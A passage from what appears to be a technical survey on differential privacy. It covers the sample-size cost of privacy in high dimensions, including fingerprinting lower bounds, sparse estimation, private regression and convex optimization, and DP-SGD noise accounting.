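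In the privacy setting, the pirates are the people in a dataset and the strings are their yes/no answers. If everyone has the same bit in some position, anyone can recover that bit from a published average that is accurate to within 1/3. The published averages therefore work as a pooled copy, and anyone who knows the code can use them to identify a person in the dataset. A private method must not allow this, so with d questions it needs at least about √d people even for this crude accuracy, whereas about log d are enough without privacy.

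Later proofs dropped the cryptography. Brown (2026) explains the argument in *Score Attack and Fingerprinting*, lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, using a score that an attacker could compute for any person. For each of the d questions, the attacker multiplies the error of the published average (published value minus population average) by the difference between the person's answer and the population average, then adds up the products. The score tends to be positive if the published averages err toward the person's answers.

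If a method is accurate, the scores of the people in the data must have a positive expected sum. Let μ be the population average for one question and g(μ) the average value the method publishes for such a population. For answers of 1 and −1, the expected product of the published value and the sum of everyone's deviations from μ is exactly (1 − μ²)·g′(μ), where g′ is the slope of g. An accurate method has g(μ) close to μ, so its slope is close to 1 and the expected product is positive. A method that always published zero would have a slope of zero and an expected product of zero, but it would be wrong for most populations. To rule out methods that happen to suit one population, the proof draws each μ at random between −1 and 1. The expected sum of the scores is then at least d(1/3 − α²), where α is again the typical error per coordinate. For the ordinary average, the expected sum is 2d/3.

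For someone from the same population who is not in the data, the published errors are independent of that person's answers, so the score averages zero. Its standard deviation is at most α√d, the typical length of the error vector. An accurate method therefore gives outsiders small scores.

Privacy links the two cases. If we replace a person in the data with a stranger, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ. For ε up to 1, this means that the expected score of someone in the data is at most 2ε·α√d, plus a term that is negligible when δ is far below 1/n. Adding up n people and comparing with the minimum that accuracy requires gives

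d(1/3 − α²) ≤ 2nε·α√d, and so n ≥ √d/(6αε) for small α.

Accurate answers to d questions must have a total correlation of order d with the people in the data. Privacy limits each person's contribution to about εα√d, so the data must include at least on the order of √d/(εα) people.

The bound depends on d, α and ε in the same way as the noise of the Gaussian mechanism, but its constant is loose. For 1,000 questions, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, it gives about 105 people, fewer than the 400 that sampling error alone requires. The mechanism needs about 7,000. Comparing √d/(6αε) with 1/α² shows that no private method can match the non-private accuracy until n exceeds about d/(36ε²). The Gaussian mechanism matches it at about 8d·ln(1/δ)/ε². A better method could in principle lower the 114,500 in the example, but the required sample would still grow in proportion to d/ε².

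The factor ln(1/δ) is also unavoidable. Steinke and Ullman (2015) prove this in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* by running a private method for n records on a dataset of only n/k people, with each person's record copied k times. Changing one person now changes k records, so the guarantee weakens to about kε, with a larger δ, but stays meaningful while k is no more than about ln(1/δ)/ε. A version of the fingerprinting bound still applies to the n/k distinct people, and multiplying by k gives n of order √(d·ln(1/δ))/(αε).

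Steinke and Ullman prove this for averages of a fixed dataset. Cai and colleagues extend it to population averages by sampling people at random from a hard dataset. They show that the total squared error must be at least on the order of d/n + d² ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²), which the Gaussian mechanism achieves for bounded data. Their theorem requires δ to shrink somewhat faster than 1/n.

### Total error and the worst coordinate

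Whether privacy requires many more samples in high dimensions depends on how we measure accuracy. So far α has been the typical error per coordinate. Suppose instead the agency promises that all d of its averages are accurate to within α. Without privacy, this raises the sample size only a little, because large sampling errors are so rare that the worst of d averages is typically off by only about √(2 ln(2d)) standard errors. The sample size then grows like log d/α². Privacy adds a term of order √d/α at fixed ε, as Kamath and colleagues explain in their comparison with earlier lower bounds.

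The next table uses α = 0.1 (an error of five percentage points in the share of yes answers), ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and applies the √(2 ln(2d)) rule to both methods:

| Questions (d) | Non-private n | Private n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,060 | 4,800 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,980 | 59,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,900 | 703,000 | 242 |

Going from a hundred questions to a million almost triples the sample needed without privacy and multiplies the sample needed with privacy by nearly 150. For a fixed set of questions, privacy still adds relatively few people if the accuracy target is strict enough. With 10,000 questions, the noise stops being the larger error when α falls below about 0.0048, where the required sample is about 1.7 million people with privacy and 850,000 without.

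The comparison changes if the target is the length A of the whole error vector. Holding A fixed as d grows requires each coordinate to be accurate to within about A/√d, which takes d/A² samples even without privacy. Privacy adds a term of order d/(Aε). Both terms grow in proportion to d, so their ratio depends only on A and ε. For yes/no answers with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian mechanism needs 68% more people than the non-private average at A = 0.1 and about 1% more at A = 0.01, whether d is ten or ten million. Kamath and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions privacy substantially raises the sample size for the loose guarantee on the worst coordinate, but not for the strict one on total error. This is because the non-private method also needs a sample proportional to d under the strict guarantee, not because the private method improves.

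Heavy-tailed data keep the gap from closing. *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* (Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal, 2022) shows that when the only assumption is bounded covariance, a private method needs on the order of d/(A²ε) samples to estimate a d-dimensional mean to within error A. Without privacy, the requirement is d/A², so privacy multiplies the sample size by about 1/ε at every accuracy, as it does for a single average with finite variance.

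### Pure and approximate privacy

All these results allow a small δ. With δ = 0, the agency can add Laplace noise, which must be scaled to the sum of the changes in all coordinates, 2d/n, rather than to their Euclidean length, 2√d/n. The upper bound on extra samples becomes 8d²/ε². For a thousand questions at ε = 1, that is 8 million people, 70 times as many as with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁶. For fewer than about 14 questions, Laplace noise needs fewer people.

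The difference is a real feature of the two definitions and does not come from a poor choice of noise. Steinke and Ullman compare the requirements for averages of yes/no data with error α per coordinate:

| Guarantee | Samples needed for privacy, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Pure (δ = 0) | d/(αε) |
| Approximate (δ > 0) | √(d·ln(1/δ))/(αε) |

The lower bound for pure privacy uses the same kind of counting argument as the minimum sample for locating a single mean in a wide range. Suppose that in each of many datasets, about αn people share one pattern of d answers, and the remaining records are balanced and the same in every dataset. Exponentially many patterns, 2^(cd) for some constant c, are far enough apart that an accurate method must give a recognisably different answer for each. But any two datasets differ in only about αn records, and a private method can give recognisably different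 answers for that many datasets only if n is at least of order d/(εα).

With δ > 0 this argument fails, because the allowance for failure grows with group size. Beyond about ln(1/δ)/ε people, it is so large that the guarantee no longer limits anything. The Gaussian mechanism relies on this slack, and the fingerprinting argument gives the lower bound that still holds.

For data from a known, well-behaved family, the difference largely disappears. According to the summary of known results in *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023), learning a bell-curve distribution to accuracy A takes about d/A² + d/(Aε) samples under pure privacy, compared with d/A² without privacy, apart from logarithms. The patterns that raise the sample size in the counting argument need a group of people who all give the same answer to every question, and bell-curve data almost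 never contain such a group. The privacy guarantee must still hold for every dataset, and only the accuracy guarantee assumes bell-curve data.

### Coordinates with unequal spread

The d/ε² rule assumes that every coordinate varies equally. In real records, a few measurements often vary a lot and most hardly vary at all. If the analyst knows the standard deviation s_j of each coordinate, and values stay within about s_j of the centre, it is best to give coordinate j noise with variance proportional to s_j. The privacy part of the total squared error is then 2(s₁ + … + s_d)²/(ρn²), which matches the earlier formula when all s_j = 1. If the standard deviations fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, their sum stays below 1.65 however many coordinates there are. For a thousand such coordinates at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound on extra samples is about 290 instead of 114,500.

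Earlier work showed that for bell-curve data with a known covariance matrix (the table of variances and correlations), the error of a private mean estimate depends only on the spread of the data and not on d. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the covariance is unknown, the dimension matters again in small samples.

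The hard case is data that vary only within a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. If the subspace is known, a private method has to add noise only in those k directions to hide any one person. A sample of fewer than k people doesn't determine all k directions, and the missing ones could point anywhere, so the method has to add noise in all d. With d = 1,000,000, k = 1,000 and 100 people, the error is about √(d/k) ≈ 32 times as large as if the subspace were known, up to logarithmic factors. Once the sample size n exceeds about k + 1/ε, a private method can learn the subspace exactly, and this extra error disappears.

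If the analyst knows that the coordinates are uncorrelated but doesn't know their variances, the penalty is a constant factor, up to logarithms, once n reaches about d^(1/3), which is 100 people for a million coordinates.

The problem becomes much harder under the stricter requirement that the error in each direction be small relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Gaucher and colleagues prove that with n ≤ d − 2 people, any private method has at most an nδ chance of a finite error in the worst case. If the covariance is known, a finite error is possible at essentially any sample size.

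### What sparsity saves

Sometimes only a few of the d averages differ from zero. A geneticist who compares two groups of patients at thousands of positions in the genome may expect real differences at about twenty of them. Cai and colleagues study this case with an algorithm called peeling, which runs for s rounds, where s is the assumed number of non-zero averages. In each round, it adds Laplace noise to the absolute value of every remaining clipped average and selects the coordinate with the highest noisy value. It then publishes the s selected averages with fresh noise and sets all others to zero.

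Each round reveals only which coordinate won, so the noise grows with √s and not with √d. The number of coordinates enters through the largest of d noise values, which for Laplace noise grows like log d. The total squared error is of order

s·log d/n + (s·log d)²·ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²)

for bounded data, which is the earlier formula with d replaced by s·log d. For s = 20 and d = 1,000,000, s·log d is about 276.

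The constants cancel much of this gain. With the noise scale given by Cai and colleagues for answers of 1 and −1, and with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the largest of a million noise values in one round of peeling is about 6,400/n, which falls to 0.1 at around 64,000 people. Adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate requires about 700,000 people to reach 0.1, about 11 times as many. The non-private average needs about 2,900.

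Cai and colleagues also test the method on genetic data from 387 adults with schizophrenia, measured at 2,000 positions. They draw between 50 and 120 people from each of two groups, pair them at random, and estimate the differences between the groups with s = 20. The experiment uses ε = 0.5, but δ = 10m^(−1.1) for m pairs, which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.05 for 120. A method that published each person's full record with a probability of 5% would satisfy even the smaller δ, so the experiment cannot show that a hundred people are enough for meaningful privacy. Their simulations use the same formula, and δ is still about 3/n at the largest sample size, 100,000.

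Researchers only partly know how much sparsity can reduce the sample size under approximate privacy. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the algorithm's error up to logarithmic factors when δ = 0 or when s·log d is no larger than a power of log n. Beyond that range, their lower bound stops growing with s, while the algorithm's error keeps growing.

For some quantities, sparsity does not remove the dimension from the private sample size. Suppose an analyst wants the covariance matrix of d measurements, and each measurement correlates with at most k others. The non-private sample size grows like k²·log d/α², so the number of measurements hardly matters. The best private algorithm, from *Improved Private Sparse Covariance Estimation with Multiscale Threshold Tests* (2026), needs on the order of k√d/(αε) additional samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower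 bound over part of the parameter range. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) proves its lower bound for approximate privacy with the same kind of fingerprinting argument used for averages.

An analyst who needs only one of the d numbers can avoid the larger sample that dimension requires by releasing only that number. At ε = 1, releasing one survey average takes at most 8 extra people, however many questions the survey contains. Releasing one coefficient from a fitted model is harder, because its value depends on all the other coefficients. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (Asi, Duchi and Talwar, 2025) develops methods for this case. They first compute a private bound on how far one person could move the chosen coefficient, then add noise scaled to that bound. Releasing a single coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment,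 removes the factor d that appears in the squared privacy error for the full vector.

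## Regression and convex models

In a large sample, an estimated regression coefficient behaves almost like an average of people's data. If an analyst fits a logistic regression to n randomly chosen people, the error in each coefficient roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ depends on the population. Smith (2011), in *Privacy-preserving Statistical Estimation with Optimal Convergence Rates*, uses this property to build private versions of such estimates whose accuracy approaches that of the non-private ones as n grows.

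Smith's result requires slightly more than an estimate whose distribution approaches a bell curve. The estimate's bias must also shrink at least as fast as 1/n, and its third moment must stay bounded, so that huge errors are rare. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions when no feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, meets them for most models with a fixed number of parameters. Many statistics that measure how well a model fits do not meet them.

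### Fitting the model in blocks

Smith's algorithm divides the records at random into k blocks and fits the model separately on each. One person's record is in only one block, so it can change only one of the k estimates, however unstable the fitting procedure is. The algorithm then averages the k estimates privately. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced this approach, called subsample-and-aggregate, in 2007.

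The algorithm needs a clipping range to average the estimates. It uses a quarter of ε to estimate their lower quartile privately and another quarter to estimate the upper quartile. The midpoint of the quartiles and the distance between them are rough measures of centre and spread. The algorithm clips the k estimates to a much wider interval around the centre, averages them, and adds Laplace noise using the remaining half of ε. For a model with d coefficients, it repeats this for each coefficient with a privacy budget of ε/d.

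Averaging k models, each fit on its own block of n/k records, gives the same variance as one fit on all the data. Each block's estimate has variance kσ²/n, and because the k estimates are independent, averaging them divides the variance by k, giving σ²/n.

Averaging the estimates from k blocks does not reduce the bias they share. Each fit on n/k records has a bias of order k/n, and so does the average. This bias is negligible beside the sampling error σ/√n only if k is much smaller than √n. With too few blocks, however, each estimate has a large weight in the average, so hiding one requires a lot of noise.

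For example, take a million records with σ = 1, and suppose a fit on m records has a bias of 2/m. Let ε = 1, and clip each block's estimate at four of its standard deviations on either side of the centre:

| Blocks (k) | Records per block | Sampling error | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 |
| 300 | 3,333 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
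| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |

No choice of k makes both the bias and the noise small at this sample size. With a fixed clipping multiple, the noise is proportional to 1/√(kn) and the bias to k/n, so the best k grows as n^(1/3) and both errors fall as n^(−2/3). Their ratio to the sampling error falls as n^(−1/6), so cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many records, compared with a hundred times as many for a plain average.

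Smith's own settings converge even more slowly. He uses k = n^0.4 blocks and an interval that widens with k, which simplifies the proof because it covers estimates with fairly heavy tails. With a million records, there are about 250 blocks and the interval is nearly 120 block standard deviations wide. At ε = 1 the noise is about 21 times the sampling error, and the ratio shrinks only as n^(−0.027). Anyone using the method would choose a narrower interval. The noise scale printed in the paper is a quarter of what half the privacy budget requires, but the limit is the same either way.

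Smith measures the difference between the private and non-private estimates by the largest gap between the probabilities that their distributions assign to the same interval. He proves that this gap tends to zero as n grows. When the gap is below 0.05, the private estimate's median error is at most about 12% larger than that of a normally distributed estimate. (Smith gives 5%, which is too low for a normal distribution.) The gap still tends to zero if the number of coefficients d and 1/ε grow with n, provided both stay below n^c for some small constant c. The theorem gives no value for c and no rate of convergence, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether 10,000 records are enough.

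### How large n must be for one coefficient

Asi and colleagues give a method for releasing a single coefficient. How far one record can move that coefficient depends on the curvature of the average loss around the fitted parameters. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, one record can shift the fit a long way in that direction. The method must therefore check privately that the loss curves enough in every direction before it can add only a little noise.

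The required sample size n depends on d and on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Ignoring constants and a factor of ln(1/δ)/ε, n must be much larger than κd if the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius √d, and much larger than κd^(3/2) if each feature can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Once n is that large, the noise is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Asi and colleagues do not know whether every method needs this many samples.

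In their simulated regressions with 5, 10 and 20 features, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the private curvature estimate was zero whenever there were 160 or fewer records per feature, which leaves the method no basis for releasing the coefficient. They also fitted logistic regressions to 2018 census survey data to predict from 17 features whether a person earned more than $40,000. The condition number κ was about 300 in California and 450 in Michigan, so κd^(3/2) is about 21,000 and 32,000. At privacy budgets of ε = 2, 4 and 8, the error dropped sharply only at around 400,000 records, or more than 20,000 per feature. With fewer records, their implementation mostly fell back on an older method with half the budget.

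### The cost of privacy in convex training

Another approach is to use the model only for prediction, so it needs a low loss but its coefficients need not be close to the true ones. Linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two groups with as wide a margin as possible) all minimise a convex (single-valley) loss. The next section covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The bounds below assume that each record's loss gradient has length at most 1 and that the parameters lie in a region of fixed size.

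Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied the loss on the training data itself. For δ > 0, the best private method has an average training loss above the minimum by about

√d/(nε),

up to logarithmic factors. The formula has a simple source. If one record can change the average gradient by at most 2/n, then noise that hides this change has a length of order √d/(nε). An optimiser that misjudges the slope by that much, over a region of fixed size, can end up that much too high.

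The lower bound follows from the lower bound in d for private averages. Suppose each person has a vector x and the loss is the negative of the inner product of the parameters with x. The best parameters in a ball around zero then point in the direction of the average x. A private optimiser with a loss below the bound would estimate this direction more accurately than the bound for averages allows.

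For models that will be used on new data, the relevant quantity is excess risk. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, prove that the best possible excess risk is of order

1/√n + √(d·ln(1/δ))/(nε),

apart from the exact power of the logarithm. The first term is the non-private excess risk and the second is the 2014 result for training loss. They are equal at n = d·ln(1/δ)/ε², and beyond that the privacy term is the smaller one. The best earlier guarantee was much worse, falling only as n^(−1/4) when there were about as many parameters as records.

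Their algorithm is a form of gradient descent. At each of T steps it averages the gradients of a random batch of records, adds Gaussian noise, and moves the parameters by η times the result. With the size of the parameter region and the gradient limit set to 1, the proof bounds the excess risk by

1/(2ηT) + (η/2)·(1 + 16Td·ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²)) + ηT/n.

The first term is the error from taking too few steps or steps that are too small. The second is the error from random movement caused by using batches (the 1 in the brackets) and by the privacy noise (the fraction). The last is the error from overfitting, since the model can depend more on any one record as the algorithm takes more steps.

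When n is at least 4d·ln(1/δ)/ε², the algorithm takes T = n/8 steps with η = 1/√T. The error bound is about 3.2/√n without noise, and the noise multiplies it by about 1 + 0.9·d·ln(1/δ)/(nε²). For 1,000 parameters, a million records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the noise raises the bound by 2.5%, which about 50,000 more records would offset. As with averages, the number of extra records needed levels off as the dataset grows. It stays near 1.8·d·ln(1/δ)/ε², apart from the slow growth of ln(1/δ) when δ shrinks with n. These figures compare two error bounds, and real errors can be much smaller than either.

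Private training does not have to be slower either. In the example, the 2019 algorithm takes 125,000 steps with about 1,400 records each, or 177 passes over the data. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) gives algorithms that reach the same excess risk in a single pass if the loss is reasonably smooth. One of them uses larger batches towards the end, because noise from later steps helps hide the early records but the last records have no later noise to protect them.

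With δ = 0, the privacy term is d/(nε) instead, and the two terms are equal at n = d²/ε². For 1,000 parameters at ε = 1, that is a million records, compared with 27,600 at δ = 10⁻¹².

### Why the gap closes first on new data

The non-private model reaches the minimum of the training loss, so its excess training loss is zero. Any excess in the private model is therefore caused by privacy, and it grows with √d at every sample size n. This gap shrinks as n grows, but its ratio to the non-private excess is always infinite.

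On new data, the non-private model also falls short of the best model, by about 1/√n (the sampling term). Part of its advantage over the private model on the training data comes from fitting chance features of that sample, which doesn't help on new data. With 1,000 parameters, ε = 1 and 1,000 records, the privacy term and the sampling term are both about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million records, the privacy term is 0.00003 and the sampling term is 0.001, so privacy accounts for about 3% of the total.

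Comparing training losses will therefore overestimate how much worse a private model performs on new data. The comparison has to use records that neither model saw in training.

### Easy problems need more data to match

The threshold of d/ε² assumes that the non-private excess risk falls as 1/√n. On easier problems it falls faster, and the private model needs more records to catch up, as with the end points of an interval. If the non-private excess risk fell as n^(−3/4) and the privacy term stayed at √d/(nε), the two would be equal at n = d²/ε⁴. For 1,000 parameters at ε = 1, this raises the threshold from 1,000 records to a million.

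The privacy term also falls faster in one class of easy problems, those with a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. Near the minimum, the excess loss grows roughly as the square of the distance from it, so small errors in the parameters matter much less. The non-private excess risk is of order 1/n, and Feldman and colleagues give an algorithm whose privacy term is of order d/(n²ε²), up to logarithms, so the threshold is again about d/ε². Estimating an average is a problem of this kind, with squared distance as the loss. Dividing the earlier yes/no answers by √d, so that each record has length 1, turns the squared error d/n + 2d²/(ρn²) into 1/n + 2d/(ρn²).

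On some other easy problems, more data does not close the relative gap between private and non-private error. In an interpolation problem, the same parameters minimise every person's loss at once, as when the features in a linear regression determine the outcome exactly. If the losses are also smooth, non-private methods reach an excess risk of order 1/n. Asi, Chadha and colleagues (2022), in *Private optimization in the interpolation regime*, prove that with δ = 0, on some of these problems, any private method has an excess loss on a fixed dataset of at least order d/(nε). This bound and the non-private error both fall as 1/n, so more data never brings the ratio of private to non-private error below about d/ε. For δ > 0, they prove a lower bound of order 1/(nε), but only for problems with a single parameter.

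If the average loss also grows at least as fast as the squared distance from the minimum, private training needs far fewer records. Each person's gradient is zero at the shared solution, so the gradients and each person's influence shrink as the algorithm approaches it. Asi, Chadha and colleagues run the training in stages on separate parts of the data. After each stage they restrict the search to a smaller region, lower the limit on each person's gradient and reduce the noise in proportion. Privacy must hold even if real data don't fit this pattern, so they enforce the current limit by capping the slope of each person's loss, as Lowy does.

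With δ = 0, the number of samples needed for excess loss α is then of order

1/α^ρ + (d/ε)·ln(1/α),

where ρ can be any fixed positive number. Without interpolation it is 1/α + d/(ε√α). For d = 100, ε = 1 and α = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the privacy term falls from 10,000 records to about 900. But non-private training gains even more, because its error falls exponentially with n, so it needs a number of records of order ln(1/α). The private requirement is still about d/ε times as large. Asi, Chadha and colleagues prove that the term (d/ε)·ln(1/α) is unavoidable under pure privacy. They also prove that a method without a polynomial term like 1/α^ρ cannot have the best possible error on ordinary, non-interpolating data.

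### Measured learning curves

The earliest experiments with private regression used small privacy budgets and moderately large datasets. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, compared two methods with δ = 0. Output perturbation fits the model normally and adds noise to the coefficients. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the average loss, then minimises the result. Both need a regularisation penalty, which discourages large coefficients and limits how far one record can move the fit. With n records and penalty strength Λ, replacing one record moves the coefficients by at most 2/(nΛ).

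They also show that, for a logistic regression whose best coefficients have length 1, objective perturbation reaches excess risk α with about 1/α² + d·ln d/(αε) records, while output perturbation needs a further d·ln d/(α^1.5·ε). With both methods, the extra records needed for privacy become negligible compared with 1/α² as α shrinks, but this happens at a much larger α with objective perturbation.

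The table gives their test errors for logistic regression at ε = 0.1. The Adult data record whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the KDDCup99 data record whether a network connection is part of a denial-of-service attack.

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Always guessing "no" | Non-private | Objective perturbation | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,220 | 105 | 25% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 24.0% |
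| KDDCup99 | 70,000 | 119 | 19% | 0.16% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

On Adult, output perturbation does only slightly better than a constant guess. The theory predicts a visible gap between private and non-private accuracy at these dataset sizes, since d²/ε² is over a million for both datasets.

On Adult, the best non-private model uses a tiny penalty, Λ = 10⁻⁷, while objective perturbation works best with Λ = 10^(−2.5). A non-private model with that stronger penalty has an error of 19.0%, so 3.6 of the 6.3 percentage points of accuracy lost to privacy come from the penalty and 2.7 from the noise. Like a narrower clipping range, a stronger penalty reduces the noise but adds bias. With more records, an analyst can use a weaker penalty, and both parts of the gap shrink. The table still makes the private methods look better than they are, because Chaudhuri and colleagues picked the best Λ for each method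 without accounting for what that choice reveals about the data.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' learning curves on the KDDCup99 data, at ε = 0.01 and 0.05, include a private choice of the penalty Λ. The procedure trains five private models, each with a different penalty and a separate fifth of the training data, and then makes a noisy choice between them using a further 25,000 records. Each model had 60,000 to 120,000 of the 300,000 to 600,000 training records, while the non-private model trained on all of them with each penalty in turn. The non-private error was flat over this range. The private errors usually fell as the data grew, and objective perturbation was the more accurate private method throughout. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not run the procedure on the Adult dataset because it was too small.

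Sheng and Fang (2024), in *Differentially Private Log-Location-Scale Regression Using Functional Mechanism*, report that the gap between private and non-private accuracy almost closes. Log-location-scale regression is a family of models for skewed quantities such as the time until a machine fails. Their method approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic polynomial, adds Laplace noise to each coefficient, and maximises the noisy polynomial. The coefficients are sums over all records, so they grow with the number of records while the noise stays the same size.

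They simulated data with 35 features, trained on 80% of the records, tested on the rest and repeated each run 100 times at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. For the version based on the extreme-value distribution, the median relative prediction errors were:

| Records | Non-private error | Private error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 30,000 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

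The gap shrinks faster than 1/n, as expected if the squared noise adds to an existing error. The non-private error hardly changes because it is close to the minimum set by the randomness that Sheng and Fang built into the simulated outcomes.

The number of features mattered as much as the number of records. With 5,000 records and 20 features, the version based on the logistic distribution had private and non-private errors of about 0.45. At 26 features the private error was 0.54 and the non-private error 0.40, and at 36 features the private error was 0.79. Sheng and Fang also tested their method on real data from 94 aircraft engines, where the private error rose when they increased the number of features from three to six, even at ε = 5.

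There are two reasons to doubt the exact sample sizes in the simulation. Sheng and Fang scale each feature by its smallest and largest value in the data, which depend on individual records, and their privacy proof does not account for this. The results are also surprisingly good given the noise, which should have ruined the fit. For 35 features at ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 177 on each coefficient of the polynomial. With the scaling they describe, the part of a coefficient that reflects a feature's slope is only about 10, even with 48,000 training records. If the simulation used features on a larger scale, the results are plausible, but the guarantee is then weaker than ε = 0.5 and a model with the full guarantee would need more data.

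## Training by noisy gradients

A neural network's loss is non-convex, and there is usually no useful limit on how far one record could move the trained parameters. Output perturbation, which adds noise only after training, would need enough noise to cover the worst case, and that much noise would destroy the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore limits each record's influence during training. Its algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), resembles the noisy gradient descent that Bassily and colleagues analyse for convex losses, but it also clips each record's gradient.

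### One step of DP-SGD

Take N training records, a model with d parameters and a clipping length C. One step goes as follows:

1. Put each record into the batch independently with probability q, so that the batch holds B = qN records on average.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d coordinates, and divide by B.
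5. Move the parameters against this noisy average, by a distance that the learning rate sets.
6. Enter the step's privacy cost in the privacy accountant.

The noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T together determine the privacy guarantee. How well the model learns depends more directly on the noise-batch ratio σ̄ = σ/B, the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient when C = 1. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio as its main variable. With σ = 1, batches of 100 and 10,000 receive the same noise on the summed gradient, but the noise on the average is 100 times smaller for the larger batch. The rest of this section sets C = 1 unless stated otherwise, since C only rescales the gradients and the noise together.

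### Why random batches reduce the privacy cost

Suppose one record's clipped gradient has length 1 and always points the same way. If the record is in every batch, it shifts the sum by 1 at every step, and each step costs ρ = 1/(2σ²). If it is in a batch with probability 0.01, and no outsider learns which batches, it shifts the sum by 1 about once in a hundred steps. When σ is large, the noise blurs this so thoroughly that it looks like a shift of 0.01 at every step. Since the cost depends on the square of the shift, it falls by a factor of q², and T steps cost about

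ρ = q²T/(2σ²).

*Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) proves that the two descriptions become indistinguishable as the number of steps grows. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) finds numerically that the formula works well when σ is above about 2. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ρ = 0.031 and ε ≈ 1.23, close to the 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues obtain with their accountant.

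The formula fails for smaller σ because the few steps that used the record begin to stand out from the noise. Sander and colleagues describe a "privacy wall" at about σ = 0.5, below which ε rises too steeply for a meaningful guarantee.

Random batches save computing time, but they do not reduce the noise on the average. Solving the formula for σ gives σ = q√(T/(2ρ)), and dividing by B = qN gives

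σ̄ = √(T/(2ρ))/N.

The batch size has cancelled out, but Räisä and colleagues compute the exact noise for finite numbers of steps and find that σ/q is always above its full-batch value, with the largest gap at the smallest batches. Small batches also add sampling variance, though this seems harmless in practice. When Sander and colleagues held σ̄ and T fixed and enlarged the batch, accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and fell slightly on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Large batches help private training mainly because they keep σ out of the range where ε rises sharply.

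The q² saving requires batches drawn at random in the way the accountant assumes. Independent draws leave out more than a third of the records in an average pass over the data and are slow to implement on large datasets. Many engineers therefore shuffle the data, cut it into batches and report the ε for independent draws, as Abadi and colleagues did in 2016. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) call this practice undesirable in *DP-λCGD*. A newer scheme assigns every record to one random batch and repeats that assignment in each pass. It has its own accountant and needs slightly more noise.

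### How the noise shrinks with the dataset

The formula for σ̄ is exact when every batch contains the whole dataset (q = 1). Adding or removing one record then changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 1, so T steps give ρ = T/(2σ²), and dividing σ by N gives the noise on the average gradient. If the guarantee must cover replacing a record, the sum can change by 2, and both the noise and the required N double. The d coordinates of the noise are independent, so the noise vector has length about σ̄√d.

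For a model with one million parameters trained for 1,000 steps at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives ρ ≈ 1.05, so σ is about 21.8 for full batches. The last two columns of the table show the batch size at which σ would be 2 and the number of full-batch steps that would bring the noise length back up to 0.44.

| Records (N) | Noise-batch ratio | Noise length | Batch size for σ = 2 | Steps at noise length 0.44 |
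|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.00044 | 0.44 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.000044 | 0.044 | 46,000 | 100,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0000044 | 0.0044 | 460,000 | 10,000,000 |

At 50,000 records, the noise has a length of 0.44. The average of many clipped gradients is much shorter than the clipping length of 1, because the gradients of different records point in different directions. If the average has a length of 0.1, the noise is more than four times as long as the average at 50,000 records and less than a twentieth as long at 5 million. Even noise longer than the average does not stop training, because almost all of it is perpendicular to the gradient, and its typical size along any one direction is only σ̄. The perpendicular noise does harm by moving the parameters in directions where the loss curves upward.

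### Two ways to use extra data

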